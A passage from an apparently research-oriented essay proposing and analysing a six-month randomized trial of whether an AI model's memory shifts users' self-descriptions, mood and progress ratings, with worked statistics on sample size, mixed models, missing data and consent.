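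In the studies that Musil and Preglej tabulate, correlations between coders range from 0.85 to 0.98. This shows that coders apply a scheme consistently, but not that they understand what respondents meant. Their review cites a 1966 objection that the analyst decides what each statement means without knowing the respondent's circumstances. The answers also depend on what people have just been thinking about. In experiments the review describes, people who had just seen words like "I" and "mine" mostly gave personal descriptions, while those who had seen "we" and "ours" mostly described themselves as members of groups. A chat with the assistant about family could also influence the answers, so researchers should schedule the test independently of when people use the assistant.

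A higher score on the clarity scale is not necessarily an improvement, because an assistant that sums up a user in one neat sentence may raise her score whether or not the sentence is right. Osler makes a similar point about fitness trackers, drawing on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who argues that numbers can make people feel they understand something better than they do.

### How much do the answers vary anyway?

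People's ratings of their own traits are stable. In *Effects of Reflective Processes on Social–Emotional Trait Development in Adulthood*, self-ratings of emotional stability on two occasions correlated at 0.90, and self-ratings of extraversion at 0.91. Implicit measures of the same traits, which don't ask people to rate themselves directly, correlated at only 0.44 and 0.58.

Even a correlation of 0.90 leaves room for individual changes. If ratings are equally spread out on both occasions, the standard deviation of the changes is

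√(2 × (1 − *r*)) × SD,

where *r* is the correlation and SD is the standard deviation of the ratings. With *r* = 0.90 this comes to 0.45 SD, so a user whose rating moves by 0.4 SD hasn't done anything unusual. With *r* = 0.44 it is 1.06 SD.

People's free descriptions of themselves vary more over time than their trait ratings. When older adults answered "Who am I?" twice over eight weeks, many gave quite different answers, although their personality scores hardly changed. Descriptions that people consider central tend to last longer than peripheral ones, so researchers could ask respondents to mark the five statements that matter most to them and analyse those separately.

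*Agency and Communion in Brief Entire Life Narratives Across the Life Span* coded life stories for agency, which covers achievement and independence, and communion, which covers closeness to others. It also coded unfulfilled versions of both themes. People who scored high on a theme tended to score high again four years later, with medium to large correlations. But these correlations would stay the same if everyone's story shifted equally toward achievement, and they don't show how much two tellings a few months apart would differ.

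Self-descriptions also change with ordinary life. Musil and Preglej recount Kuhn's finding from 1960 that students identified more with their field with each year they completed. A chemistry student might well start calling herself a chemist at about the same time whether her assistant remembers her coursework or remembers nothing.

A conversation with an AI can shift identity ratings within minutes, even when the AI has no stored information about the user. In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) had 92 Americans rate themselves on 20 traits from 0 to 100, chat with GPT-4o for about nine minutes, and rate themselves again. A random half discussed personal topics, such as what they would do if money were no object, while the rest discussed topics such as why cats are popular online. The researchers compared each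 person's ratings with GPT-4o's average from filling in the same scale 100 times.

People's ratings moved closer to the model's by an average of 1.8 points per trait after personal conversations and 0.8 points after the other conversations, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.026). Only 13 of the 46 people in the personal group noticed any change in how they saw themselves. Few messages mentioned the measured traits, so direct comments on people's personalities probably don't explain the shift.

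The effect was small compared with the ordinary variation in participants' ratings, which changed by an average of 7.8 points per trait, in either direction, between the two surveys. It may also have a simpler explanation than people taking on the model's personality. If the model gave itself a flattering profile, anyone who felt better about herself after a pleasant chat would have moved closer to it. The experiment can't separate these explanations because everyone talked to the same model, and without a follow-up it can't show whether the shift lasted.

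Users in both groups of a memory trial could drift towards the assistant's personality, so the trial also needs a measure tied to what the assistant has stored about each user.

### Matching new descriptions to the memory store

One possible test is whether people start describing themselves in terms already in the assistant's memory store. No published study appears to have used this test, so the procedure below is a proposal.

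1. Everyone uses the assistant for several weeks with withheld memory, which the software builds but doesn't supply to the assistant. On the last day, researchers save a copy of every store. Participants write their first twenty statements on a survey site that has no connection to the assistant.
2. Researchers switch memory on for a random half. The software continues to withhold memory from the rest.
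3. Six months later, everyone writes twenty statements again on the same site.
4. Coders split the statements into single descriptors, so that "tired father of two" becomes "tired" and "father of two". They compare each person's two lists, without knowing the person's group or which list came first, and mark descriptors whose meaning appears on only one list.
5. Other coders see each marked descriptor next to the saved store of the person who wrote it, again without group or date. They judge whether any entry means the same thing. Under a rule written in advance, "I never finish anything" might match "User finds it hard to stick to goals", while "I'm ambitious" would not.
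6. Researchers restore the dates, pick out the descriptors that appear only on the later list, and compare how many match in each group.

In a small hypothetical trial, each group produces 30 new descriptors. Nine match the memory store in the group with memory on, compared with six in the group with memory withheld.

| | Memory on | Memory withheld | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| New descriptors | 30 | 30 | |
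| Matches with own store | 9 (30%) | 6 (20%) | 3 (10 points) |

The estimated effect of memory is 3 matches in 30 descriptors. Researchers who studied only users with memory would have attributed all 9 matches to the assistant, which is three times as many. The comparison estimates the effect for the whole group, so it can't show which 3 of the 9 matches memory caused. With so few descriptors, chance could easily produce the whole difference. If the descriptors are treated as independent, the data are compatible with anything from about 12 percentage points fewer matches with memory to 32 points more.

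Comparing shares can also mislead if memory affects how many new descriptors people write. Suppose users with memory write only 20 new descriptors, 6 of which match, while the other group again has 6 matches out of 30. The share is higher with memory (30% against 20%), but the number of matches is the same. The main result should therefore be the average number of matching new descriptors per user, counting users who wrote none as zero.

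Counting the descriptors that appear only on the earlier list can reveal an effect that counting only new ones would miss. If users whose assistant has memory drop fewer of the descriptors that match what it has stored about them, the assistant may be helping to keep an old self-image in place, a possibility Osler raises about long depression.

### Why people resemble a store they have never seen

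The 6 matches in the group without memory can be explained without any influence from the assistant, because the software built each store from what the user had typed. The nurse may have told her assistant in February that she avoids arguments. She didn't think of this during the 12 minutes of the first test, but she does six months later. The descriptor is then new to her list, although she already saw herself that way. This must happen often, since free descriptions vary so much between occasions.

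Some matches also come from subjects that most people share. Many users talk to an assistant about work, family and exercise, and many mention the same things when asked who they are. Researchers can estimate this overlap by comparing each new descriptor with the store of a randomly chosen stranger in the trial. Suppose strangers' stores match 4 of the 30 descriptors in the group without memory and 6 of the 30 in the group with it. Then the excess specific to people's own stores is

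(9 − 6) − (6 − 4) = 1.

Two of the three extra matches would then reflect language that fits many users. Memory may still have caused those two, perhaps because users with memory read more remarks about themselves and picked up the assistant's general way of describing people. But they would not be evidence that users adopted language specific to their own history.

Vague entries are especially likely to match strangers. In 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave students a personality test, then gave them all the same description, mostly taken from an astrology book, as their individual result. On average, they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. This tendency to accept general statements as personal is now called the Forer effect. An entry such as "User is hard on herself but wants to grow" is similarly general. If the nurse starts describing herself that way because her assistant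 keeps bringing it up, this is still drift, but her agreement is poor evidence that the assistant has understood her. Coders can rate in advance how many people each entry would fit, and researchers can report matches with specific entries separately.

### Where the test can go wrong

A user's self-description may match the assistant's store because the assistant copied the user. Suppose the nurse's sister calls her a late bloomer in April. The nurse repeats the phrase to the assistant, which saves it, and in August she writes it on her list. The phrase would match her August store even though it went from her to the assistant. Withheld stores also collect users' phrases, but comparing the two groups may not cancel out the copying, because users whose assistant has memory may tell it more. Comparing descriptors only with stores saved before randomization avoids this problem but misses anything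 the assistant learned later.

People may also ask their assistant for help with their answers. If the nurse asks hers to write twenty statements about her, an assistant with memory will probably draw on its stored entries, and the list will match those entries even if her view of herself hasn't changed. An assistant without memory can offer only general suggestions, so this error would appear almost entirely in the group with memory. A time limit and a survey page that blocks pasting make getting help less convenient. Researchers should also ask people afterwards whether they had help.

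*Rewriting the Self* (2026) gives a reason not to treat assisted writing as a person's own view. Its participants received AI-written versions of their own accounts, recast from a new perspective. Their ratings of how authentic the text felt to their current self fell by an average of 1.29 points on a five-point scale. Some participants then toned down wording that was too assertive or too positive. Someone in a hurry might submit such a text unedited, and coders would then count words she would have rejected.

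A trial with hundreds of participants would produce thousands of descriptors, so researchers might use a language model to code them, but this could introduce another bias. A language model also wrote the stored entries, and a model used as a coder may be more likely to match them with descriptors in the same polished style. For example, it might match "I tend to be self-critical" with "User tends toward self-criticism" but miss "I beat myself up". Both groups will pick up some of the assistant's phrasing, but users with memory may pick up more. The model would then find extra matches in that group even if what its users meant was no closer to their stored entries.

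Human coders should therefore check a sample from each group, and researchers should report the model's agreement with them separately for each group, because a single overall figure can hide differences between the groups. Even if the model agrees with the coders on 90% of descriptors in both groups, the estimated effect of memory will be wrong if the model's errors are mostly false matches in one group and missed matches in the other.

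### Would users stand by the change?

Even a clear excess of matches does not show whether users have reason to object, so researchers can ask them at the end of the trial. They could show the nurse her new statement "I avoid conflict", the stored entry it matches and the replies in which the assistant brought it up. Then they could ask whether the statement is true of her, whether she had thought so before, and whether she still stands by it after seeing where it may have come from.

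Researchers should ask users separately whether a description fits who they are and whether it fits who they want to be. *Rewriting the Self* treated these as different kinds of authenticity, and some participants found it empowering when the rewritten text resembled the person they hoped to become. A user might say that "I'm a confident speaker" describes who they want to be but isn't true yet.

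If the nurse rejects the statement once she sees the source, she probably hadn't thought it through. But she may also reject an accurate description because she is embarrassed that software influenced her. If she stands by the statement, she may have considered it carefully, or she may be accepting a vague statement as Forer's students did. She may also trust the assistant so much that seeing it named as the source makes the description more convincing. Osler's worry about deference applies here, because the nurse's judgement may itself depend on months of the assistant's interpretations.

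As a partial check, researchers can show users whose assistant had no access to memory the stored entries that match their new statements, explain that the assistant never had access to these entries, and ask whether they stand by what they wrote. If 80% of users do so both with and without memory, those with memory may be standing by their statements only because people generally defend what they have just written. If the rate is 80% without memory and 50% with it, users seem less attached to descriptions that may have come from the assistant, although some may simply dislike the idea of having been influenced.

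Such percentages can't show whether a change was legitimate. That depends partly on how the change came about, for instance whether the assistant also brought up times when the nurse stood her ground, and whether she could question its description or discuss it with people who know her. It also depends on what counts as a fair influence on someone's view of herself, and people disagree about this even when the influence comes from a sister or a friend.

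## How should a study lasting several months be run and analysed?

No published trial has randomized an assistant's memory for longer than four weeks, so the protocol below is an untested proposal. It combines the measures of progress, mood and identity in one trial and spaces them out so that participants keep answering.

### A six-month timetable

The trial lasts 24 weeks, counted as six months of four weeks.

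| Weeks | Assistant | What researchers collect |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 (run-in) | Withheld memory for everyone | Momentary mood questions in week 4, then ratings, twenty statements and a copy of each memory store |
| End of week 4 | Random assignment | |
| 5–20 | Memory on for half the participants, still withheld for the rest | Ratings every fourth week, momentary questions in weeks 12 and 20, twenty statements in week 20 |
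| 21–24 | Memory off again for a random half of the memory group | Momentary questions, ratings and twenty statements in week 24 |

Participants answer on a survey site unconnected to the assistant, and records such as watch data or course grades go straight to the researchers. During the run-in, the assistant saves memories but doesn't use them, so that everyone has a store for later comparison and memory doesn't affect the starting ratings.

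The trial has one primary outcome for each kind of self-report, all measured in week 20:

- **Progress:** a rating from 0 to 10 of how well the past month went with one goal, which the participant chose at the start and for which a record exists.
- **Mood:** remembered mood over the past week, from 0 to 100. The recall gap then helps to show whether felt mood changed too.
- **Identity:** the number of new descriptors in the participant's twenty statements that match the store saved in week 4.

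By week 20, the memory group has had memory for 16 weeks, four times as long as in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. The study still doesn't directly measure the effects of years of use.

The last month tests carryover, the drift that persists after memory is turned off. Comparing users who lose memory in week 21 with users who keep it estimates how much of the drift fades within a month, and comparing the first group with users who never had memory estimates how much remains.

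### Group, time and their interaction

The monthly progress ratings suit a mixed model, which estimates average change in each group while allowing people to differ in where they start and how fast they change. Let *G* be 1 for users with memory and 0 for users without it, and let *t* be the number of months since random assignment. For user *i*,

*Y*ᵢₜ = β₀ + β₁*G*ᵢ + β₂*t* + β₃(*G*ᵢ × *t*) + *u*₀ᵢ + *u*₁ᵢ*t* + εᵢₜ.

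The two *u* terms are how far the user's starting level and monthly change differ from the averages, and ε is what remains unexplained.

| Coefficient | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | Average rating without memory at random assignment | 6.0 |
| β₁ | Difference between the groups at random assignment | 0.0 |
| β₂ | Monthly change without memory | +0.10 |
| β₃ | Extra monthly change with memory | −0.05 |

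After four months, users without memory average 6.0 + 4 × 0.10 = 6.4, and users with memory average 6.4 − 4 × 0.05 = 6.2. The drift is −0.2, but the memory group's ratings still rose, so without a comparison group the result would have looked like an improvement.

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, used this kind of model in a six-week trial. They randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three American institutions to a well-being app called Flourish or to a waiting list. The app's chatbot, Sunnie, has long-term memory, but students on the waiting list had no chatbot, so the trial can't isolate the effect of memory.

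Students answered surveys in weeks 0, 2, 4 and 6, which the team coded as −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. One unit of time is therefore two weeks, and the group coefficient is the difference between the groups at week 3 instead of at the start. The interaction between group and time for positive feelings was 0.22 points per unit (*p* = 0.020), so the gap widened by about 0.66 points over the six weeks. The app group was 1.09 points ahead at week 6, but part of that lead was probably there from the beginning, since random assignment rarely makes two groups exactly equal. A memory trial should therefore adjust for starting ratings when comparing the groups at week 20.

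A significant interaction also doesn't show which group changed. In the Flourish trial, resilience rose among students with the app and stayed level among those without it, while mindfulness stayed level with the app and fell without it. Memory could likewise produce drift between groups by preventing a change that would occur without it.

### A shift that happens early and then stops

The model above assumes that the effect of memory grows by the same amount every month. Suppose memory instead lowers ratings by 0.30 points in the first month and has no further effect. A straight line fitted to the five monthly differences then gives the following:

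| Months since random assignment | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Fitted line | −0.12 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.30 | −0.36 |

The line suggests that ratings are still falling by 0.06 points a month. Anyone who extended it to a year would predict a drift of −0.84, almost three times the true figure. If the researchers had taken their first rating after a month of memory, all their differences would be −0.30 and the slope would be zero, so if they looked only at the interaction, they would conclude that memory had no effect.

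In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants rated at the end of each week whether they saw the AI as more like a tool or a friend. Memory moved these ratings about 3 points out of 100 towards "friend". The ratings showed no significant trend over the four weeks, so the shift had apparently happened within the first week.

An early shift is plausible in the proposed trial too, because the assistant suddenly gains four weeks of stored history when memory comes on. A safer model estimates a separate effect for each month:

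*Y*ᵢₜ = αₜ + δₜ*G*ᵢ + *u*ᵢ + εᵢₜ, with δ₀ = 0.

Here αₜ is the average without memory in month *t*, and δₜ is the effect of memory in that month. Setting δ₀ to zero treats the groups as equal before memory is turned on. *Sensitivity Analyses for Missing in Repeatedly Measured Outcome Data* (Troendle, Sur and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar model for a 24-week trial of coaching to increase walking, with a separate effect for every week. In the memory trial, the primary result for progress would be δ₄. This estimate is less precise than a slope when change follows a straight line, but nobody yet knows what shape memory-driven drift takes.

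### How many people?

For a simple comparison of two equal groups, with an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations at the two-sided 5% level, the number needed in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² = 15.68 ÷ *d*².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from 80% power. Detecting an effect of 0.3 SD requires about 175 people per group, while detecting 0.1 SD requires about 1,568, because an effect one-third the size requires nine times as many people.

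Adjusting for participants' starting ratings can reduce these numbers. If the starting ratings have a correlation of *r* with the later ratings, the adjustment multiplies the required number by 1 − *r*². A correlation of 0.6 cuts 1,568 to about 1,004. If researchers expect 30% of participants to drop out, they have to enrol 1,004 ÷ 0.7, or about 1,435 per group.

A correlation of 0.6 may be optimistic. *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* (Walters, Jacques and colleagues, 2019) reports 464 correlations between starting and later questionnaire scores in 20 health trials. The mean was 0.50, the middle half lay between 0.41 and 0.60, and correlations tended to be lower over longer gaps.

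| Assumptions | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.3 SD, no adjustment | 175 |
| 0.1 SD, no adjustment | 1,568 |
| 0.1 SD, correlation 0.6 | 1,004 |
| 0.1 SD, correlation 0.6, 30% dropout | 1,435 |
| 0.1 SD, correlation 0.5, 30% dropout | 1,680 |

This adjustment doesn't help with the identity outcome, because nobody has any new descriptors at the start. To detect an effect of 0.1 SD on that outcome, researchers would need to enrol 1,568 ÷ 0.7 = 2,240 people per group.

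Akbulut and colleagues set 0.30 SD as the smallest effect of interest when they planned their five-day trial. They had about 330 people per group, and a simple comparison of two groups that size would detect an effect of 0.1 SD only about a quarter of the time. Whether 0.1 SD matters is debatable, because it would hardly be noticeable in one person, but a company that turns memory on by default may be producing that effect in hundreds of millions of people.

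Testing whether memory affects some users more than others usually takes many more participants than measuring its average effect. If researchers split the sample evenly into self-critical and contented users, they estimate the effect in each half from half as many people, which doubles its variance. Subtracting one effect from the other adds the two variances, so the difference has four times the variance of the average effect. Detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between the effects therefore takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of 0.1 SD, or about 6,272 per group before any adjustment.

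The exception is memory that moves users in opposite directions. If it raises ratings by 0.3 SD for half of users and lowers them by 0.3 SD for the other half, the two effects differ by 0.6 SD, and 175 people per group are enough. If researchers predict the direction correctly for only 80% of users, the difference shrinks to 0.36 SD and they need about 484 people per group.

The final month's comparison has less power than the main one because it splits the memory group in two. With 502 people in each half and a correlation of 0.6, researchers could reliably detect a difference of about 0.14 SD between those who keep memory and those who lose it. If the whole drift is only 0.1 SD, they probably couldn't tell whether it had faded.

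### When memory decides who stays

The 30% dropout rate is a guess, since short trials lose fewer people. Akbulut and colleagues lost 9.75% over five days, and over four weeks Kirk and colleagues lost about 9% of those who started treatment. In the Flourish trial, 74% of the app group and 70% of the waiting list answered the week-6 survey. After a year, Zhang and colleagues heard again from 37% of their Character.AI users.

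None of the three trials found a clear difference in dropout between groups, but equal dropout rates can still bias the results if different kinds of users leave each group. Suppose each group has 100 users, and everyone would rate their progress at 6 without memory. Memory lowers the ratings of 20 users to 4, so the memory group's true average is 5.6. If 15 of those 20 leave, the remaining 85 average 5.9. In the other group, 15 users leave because they are busy, and the average stays at 6. Dropout is 15% in both groups, but the measured difference between them is about 0.1 instead of 0.4.

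The best remedy is to keep asking people for ratings after they stop using the assistant, and to pay them for answering surveys rather than for chatting. People who miss a month should also stay in the analysis. Akbulut and colleagues analysed only people who completed all five sessions, which does little harm in a five-day trial. But only 66% of the Flourish students completed all four surveys, so the same rule could remove a large part of the sample over six months.

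A mixed model can use the ratings people gave before they left the study. It gives valid results if the data are *missing at random*, which means that whether a rating is missing depends only on information the researchers have. For example, if a user leaves after her rating falls to 4 in month two, the model can take the 4 into account. But the data don't show a fall that would have appeared in month three if she leaves before giving that month's rating.

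Troendle and colleagues simulated two kinds of missing data in a walking trial where the coaching had no effect. When missing data depended on people's last recorded step counts, an analysis of the final weeks alone was wrong by 273 steps a day on average and gave a false positive in 13% of simulated trials. The mixed model was wrong by one step, and its false-positive rate was close to the intended 5%. But when missing data also depended on the unrecorded counts, the mixed model was wrong by 285 steps and gave a false positive in 14% of trials.

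### How wrong would the missing ratings have to be?

Researchers can test how much their conclusion depends on missing ratings, even though they can't check what those ratings would have been. In a method described by Troendle and colleagues, researchers first fill in each missing value with a random draw from a model's predictions. They repeat this perhaps 100 times, analyse each completed dataset and combine the results. Then they add a fixed amount, δ, to every filled-in value and repeat the analysis for a range of δ. The *tipping point* is the value of δ at which the conclusion changes.

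The amount added, δ, should differ between the groups. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies*, a guide to missing questionnaire data in health research, describes this option. If both groups lack 30% of their ratings, adding the same δ to both leaves the difference between them unchanged, so the result will seem robust whether or not the missing ratings have biased it. Researchers can instead try many combinations of δ for the two groups. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes two drug trials that plan two-way analyses of this kind.

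Suppose the memory trial finds a drift of −0.10 SD, with a 95% range from −0.17 to −0.03, and 30% of ratings are missing in each group. Raising the memory group's filled-in ratings by δ raises the estimate by 0.3 × δ. The drift disappears if that group's missing ratings were 0.33 SD more positive than the model predicted. A difference of only 0.10 SD, which seems plausible, is enough for the range to include zero.

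The *Statistical analysis plan for the COMPARE trial*, a study of language therapy, sensibly commits the researchers in such cases to calling a result equivocal if a plausible δ overturns it. This may not happen often, since in *A review of the use of controlled multiple imputation*, shifting the missing values gave results comparable to the original analysis in seven of eight trials and contradicted it in one.

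### What else changes in six months

If a company updates the model in week 12, both groups get the new version, so the comparison between them remains fair. But the new model may use memory differently. In the tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a matching profile hardly affected one model but made another much more agreeable. A result covering the periods before and after the update would mix the effects of both versions, so it wouldn't accurately describe either one.

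Researchers can prevent updates during the study by using one fixed version of the model. Shimgekar and colleagues used one dated version of GPT-4.1-mini, and Kirk and colleagues ran a Llama model whose files anyone can download and keep. The memory software has to stay the same too. But a fixed assistant will seem dated after six months, and some participants may leave for a newer one. If updates are unavoidable, researchers can enrol people in waves a month apart, so that an update reaches some in their second month and others in their fourth. They should also log which version produced each reply.

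By week 20, the assistant's memory store holds much more than it did in week 5. Drift that grows over the months could therefore come from repeated reminders or from a fuller store. To separate the two, researchers could limit a random part of the memory group to the most recent four weeks of history, though this would require more participants. The software may also summarize its own summaries, as in Kirk and colleagues' trial, where it condensed daily summaries into weekly ones. Details from the early weeks may then disappear while general descriptions survive. Saving a dated copy of each store every month would let researchers track this loss.

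Users in the memory group may delete an unflattering entry or turn memory off. The analysis should still count them in that group, because correcting stored entries is part of using memory. People for whom the assistant's memory is withheld should also be able to delete information about themselves, but showing them the entries would expose them to the descriptions that the trial keeps from them. Researchers could let them delete everything from a chosen day, or everything stored, without displaying it.

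Outside events such as exams, holidays and bad weather affect both groups. In the Flourish trial, for example, loneliness fell among people on the waiting list as well as among app users. Enrolling participants in waves stops one event from dominating a particular month of the trial. It can't help with an event that affects only one group, such as a news story about leaked chats that makes users with the memory feature more guarded.

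### Showing that an effect is small

A trial that finds no significant drift doesn't by itself show that memory has no effect. Researchers can use an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out effects large enough to matter. Before the trial, they choose a margin, such as 0.1 SD in either direction. They test whether the effect is above −0.1 SD and, separately, whether it is below +0.1 SD, each at the 5% level. Both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely between those limits.

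Akbulut and colleagues found no significant effect of memory (*d* = −0.09) on self-efficacy, a person's belief in their ability to handle things. Their rounded figures give a 90% range of about −0.21 to +0.03, which rules out a fall of 0.3 after five days but not a fall of 0.2.

If memory has no effect, a study needs about 1,713 people per group, before any adjustment, to show with 80% power that the effect is within 0.1 SD of zero. Detecting an effect of 0.1 SD takes slightly fewer. Doubling the margin to 0.2 SD would cut the number needed to a quarter, so researchers should justify the margin by how large an effect would matter to users, not by the sample size they can manage.

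### Three outcomes, three chances to be wrong

Testing three primary outcomes gives three chances of a false positive. Holm's method keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or below. Researchers compare the smallest *p*-value with 0.05 ÷ 3 = 0.017, the next with 0.025 and the largest with 0.05, stopping at the first *p*-value above its threshold. If the results are 0.012 for mood, 0.030 for progress and 0.040 for identity, only the effect on mood counts as established.

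All three results would pass under the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Akbulut and colleagues and Kirk and colleagues both used. It limits the expected share of false positives among the positive findings, which suits studies that screen many outcomes for follow-up. Holm's method fits the proposed trial better, because people are likely to quote each of the three results on its own. The trial would need about a third more participants to keep 80% power for an outcome that must pass the strictest threshold.

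In the Flourish trial, six of the eight main well-being outcomes had an interaction with *p* below 0.05, with values from 0.020 to 0.040. None would pass either correction across the eight outcomes. All six results favoured the app, but they are weaker evidence than six unrelated results would be, because someone who feels less lonely is also likely to report more belonging.

### Consent without giving away the hypothesis

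Participants who know the study is about how memory changes self-descriptions may choose their words more carefully, especially if their assistant has memory. But they can't give meaningful consent if researchers hide what will happen to their data or what might upset them.

A reasonable compromise is to withhold the hypothesis but disclose everything that bears on the decision to take part. Before enrolling, people should learn that the software stores information from their chats from the first day, that the assistant will use it for only some participants, chosen at random, and who will be able to read it. They should also know that the surveys cover mood and identity, and that reminders of past problems can be distressing. This last warning hints at the hypothesis, but participants' safety matters more than keeping them unaware of it. Researchers can add that they will explain part of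 the study's purpose only at the end, so that anyone who objects can decline. An ethics committee would have to approve the arrangement.

Akbulut and colleagues debriefed everyone at the end, including people who had left early. They explained the trial's purpose, told participants which group they had been in, and offered to delete their survey answers and chats. One person asked for this, and their data were removed. More people might ask after six months of personal conversations, and those who disliked what their assistant remembered may be the most likely to. The sensitivity analysis should therefore treat deleted ratings like ratings lost through dropout.

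Researchers have to be able to delete a participant's data from the chat log, the memory store, the monthly backups and the samples that coders read. They should keep a list of these places, test deletion before the trial begins, and tell participants the date after which they can no longer remove their data from published averages.

### Watching for distress

Several teams have built safeguards that a longer trial could adopt. Kirk and colleagues put a "Report Harm" button in every conversation. Pressing it ended the session and alerted the team, but participants used it only for technical problems. The Flourish app scans messages for signs of serious risk, checks whether the user is safe and shows crisis resources. It also alerts trained staff, supervised by a clinical psychologist, without giving the user's name. In a pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues found that their model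 sometimes escalated the emotional tone of a conversation, so they changed its instructions in every group.

Both groups need the same safeguards, because a check-in from a trained person could itself improve a participant's mood. The software that checks for danger signs should therefore read only current messages, since access to the memory store would make it more sensitive in one group. The survey app also needs its own threshold for contacting participants, because a participant can report very low mood there for a week without mentioning it to the assistant.

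An independent committee should compare the groups during the trial and follow rules, written in advance, for when to stop it. The researchers shouldn't see these comparisons, because they may be tempted to end the trial when the results suit them.

Deciding whom to screen out is harder. Shimgekar and colleagues excluded people who reported a mental health diagnosis or substantial distress. That is prudent for a first long trial, but researchers would learn little about the people for whom reminders of a bad month may matter most.

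### What researchers need from companies

Outside researchers can run the surveys and collect the records on their own. For a trial in a commercial assistant, they need the company to provide:

- random assignment of the memory setting for each account, including a way to build a store without supplying it;
- a fixed version of the model and memory software, or a dated list of changes;
- dated copies of the memory stores, and a log of which entries the assistant received before each reply;
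- a way to delete a participant's data from all of these.

The log matters because a store shows only what the assistant could have recalled. Users' own reports of how they used the assistant are a poor substitute. To protect privacy, Cachia and colleagues collected no usage data from Flourish's servers and asked students to copy figures from the app into the survey. The students reported using the app on 3.49 days a week on average, but the averages for the three two-week periods work out to only about 2.6 days a week. The figures may differ because different students answered each survey, but without logs nobody can tell which is closer to actual use.

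Researchers can get better data without reading every conversation. The company could run an agreed classifier on its own servers and give researchers only the date of each reply that mentioned the past, plus the full text for a small sample of people who had consented. The survey answers should stay with the researchers.

The agreement should also give the researchers the right to publish whatever they find. Two of the people who wrote up the Flourish trial work for the company that makes the app, and a third advises the company and owns shares in it. They disclosed this, published their plan in advance and made their data public, which lets others check the analysis. In a trial of a default feature used by millions, it would be better if people with no stake in the company also controlled the random assignment and the analysis.

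If no company agrees, researchers can build their own assistant on a dated model, as Shimgekar and colleagues did. They would control every step in the timetable, but they would have to persuade thousands of people to use the new assistant for six months instead of the one they already use.
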